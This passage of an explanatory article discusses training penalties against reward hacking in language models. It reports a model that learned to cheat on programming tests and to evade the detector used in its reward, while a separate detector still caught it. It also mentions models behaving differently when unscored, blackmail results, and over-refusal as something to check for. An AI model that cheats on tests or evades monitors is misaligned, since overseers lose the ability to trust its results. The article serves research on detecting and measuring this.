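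The model also learned to evade one simple detector. Cheating returned to 46% of passing programs in training, while the detector rated nearly all of them as honest. HackTrace, which did not affect the reward in those runs, still flagged 96% of the cheating. This supports the advice in *Deviant Machines* to monitor a model with a detector that is not used in its training.

In a smaller test with a related model, Qwen3.5-4B, Jiang and colleagues compared how many programs passed a visible test with how many passed all the tests. A large gap suggests cheating. Two of the ten runs without a penalty had no gap, but only because the model had stopped solving anything. The researchers therefore classified the runs as cheating, honest or collapsed. Without a penalty, seven runs ended in cheating, one was honest and two collapsed. With a penalty, two ended in cheating, seven were honest and one collapsed.

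### How far the result extends

Both training experiments used small models from one family on short programming problems, and the main one ran for at most 360 steps. Larger models that work for hours on varied tasks have more ways to cheat and to hide it. The researchers also did not test deliberate attempts to fool HackTrace, beyond whatever the model learned through the penalty.

The instructions also limit how far the result generalises. The researchers told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary and said that printing the expected answers was acceptable. When they removed this permission for the original model, cheating fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9% on problems where the model could not edit the tests. The penalty therefore mostly discouraged behaviour that the instructions had allowed. Training may have a different effect on a model that cheats when its instructions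 forbid it.

No run continued after the researchers removed the penalty. The experiment shows that the model worked differently while the penalty was in force, but not how long the change would last without it.

### Cheating by current models

Cawley reported that the newest models cheat less, but this is weak evidence about the effect of penalties, because companies change many things between one model and the next. They may fix the tests that models used to exploit, write clearer instructions or add examples of honest work, any of which could reduce cheating without a penalty.

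Greater ability can also reduce cheating. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on the other 40, while its successor solves 90 honestly and cheats on 10. The cheating rate has fallen by three quarters, but both models have the same strategy of cheating whenever they cannot find an honest solution. Testing them on tasks with no honest solution would show this, because both would cheat on every task.

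To measure the effect of a penalty, a company would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the penalty and one without, and test both on the same tasks. Jiang and colleagues did this with a small model. Comparing released models cannot replace this experiment.

### Checks for a change of strategy

A developer who has such a pair of models can check several things, and two of the checks need some care.

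The first is behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Testing on new problems of the same kind, like the 60 in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, can show that the model has not merely memorised its training problems, but not how it behaves on a different kind of task. This is why Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results on blackmail were misleading. The detector must also work in the new situation. One version of HackTrace, trained only on problems where the model could edit the tests, scored 0.99 on new problems of that kind but 0.67 on problems where the model could not. Training on both kinds raised the second score to 0.997.

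The developer can also remove the penalty, continue training on the task reward alone, and record how quickly the unsafe strategy returns. It may well return eventually if it earns more task reward, so the useful comparison is with a model that never had the penalty. If the unsafe strategy takes over just as quickly in both, the penalty has left no lasting preference for the careful approach. The developer should also test the penalised model without further training, in situations where it has reason to believe that nobody is scoring it, because a reward-seeking model may behave differently there.

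There is little economic evidence on what happens when a pollution tax is removed. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, two years after introducing it, but the only estimates for that tax in Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues' review concern its introduction, not its repeal, and have a high risk of bias.

| Check | What to measure | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Unsafe acts per attempt, according to a detector that does not affect the reward | The model has only learned to evade the detector used for the penalty |
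| Attempts | All attempts to break a rule, including failed ones | The model tries as often as before but succeeds less |
| Safe successes | Tasks completed both safely and correctly, from a fixed list | Unsafe acts fell only because the model does less or chooses easier tasks |
| Refusals | Refused tasks and empty answers, for each kind of task | The model avoids risky tasks, or has begun to refuse harmless ones |
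| Unfamiliar situations | Violations and safe successes on kinds of task absent from training | The model has learned a narrow rule for its training tasks |
| Penalty removed | How soon unsafe behaviour returns, compared with a model that never had the penalty | The safe behaviour lasts only as long as the penalty |
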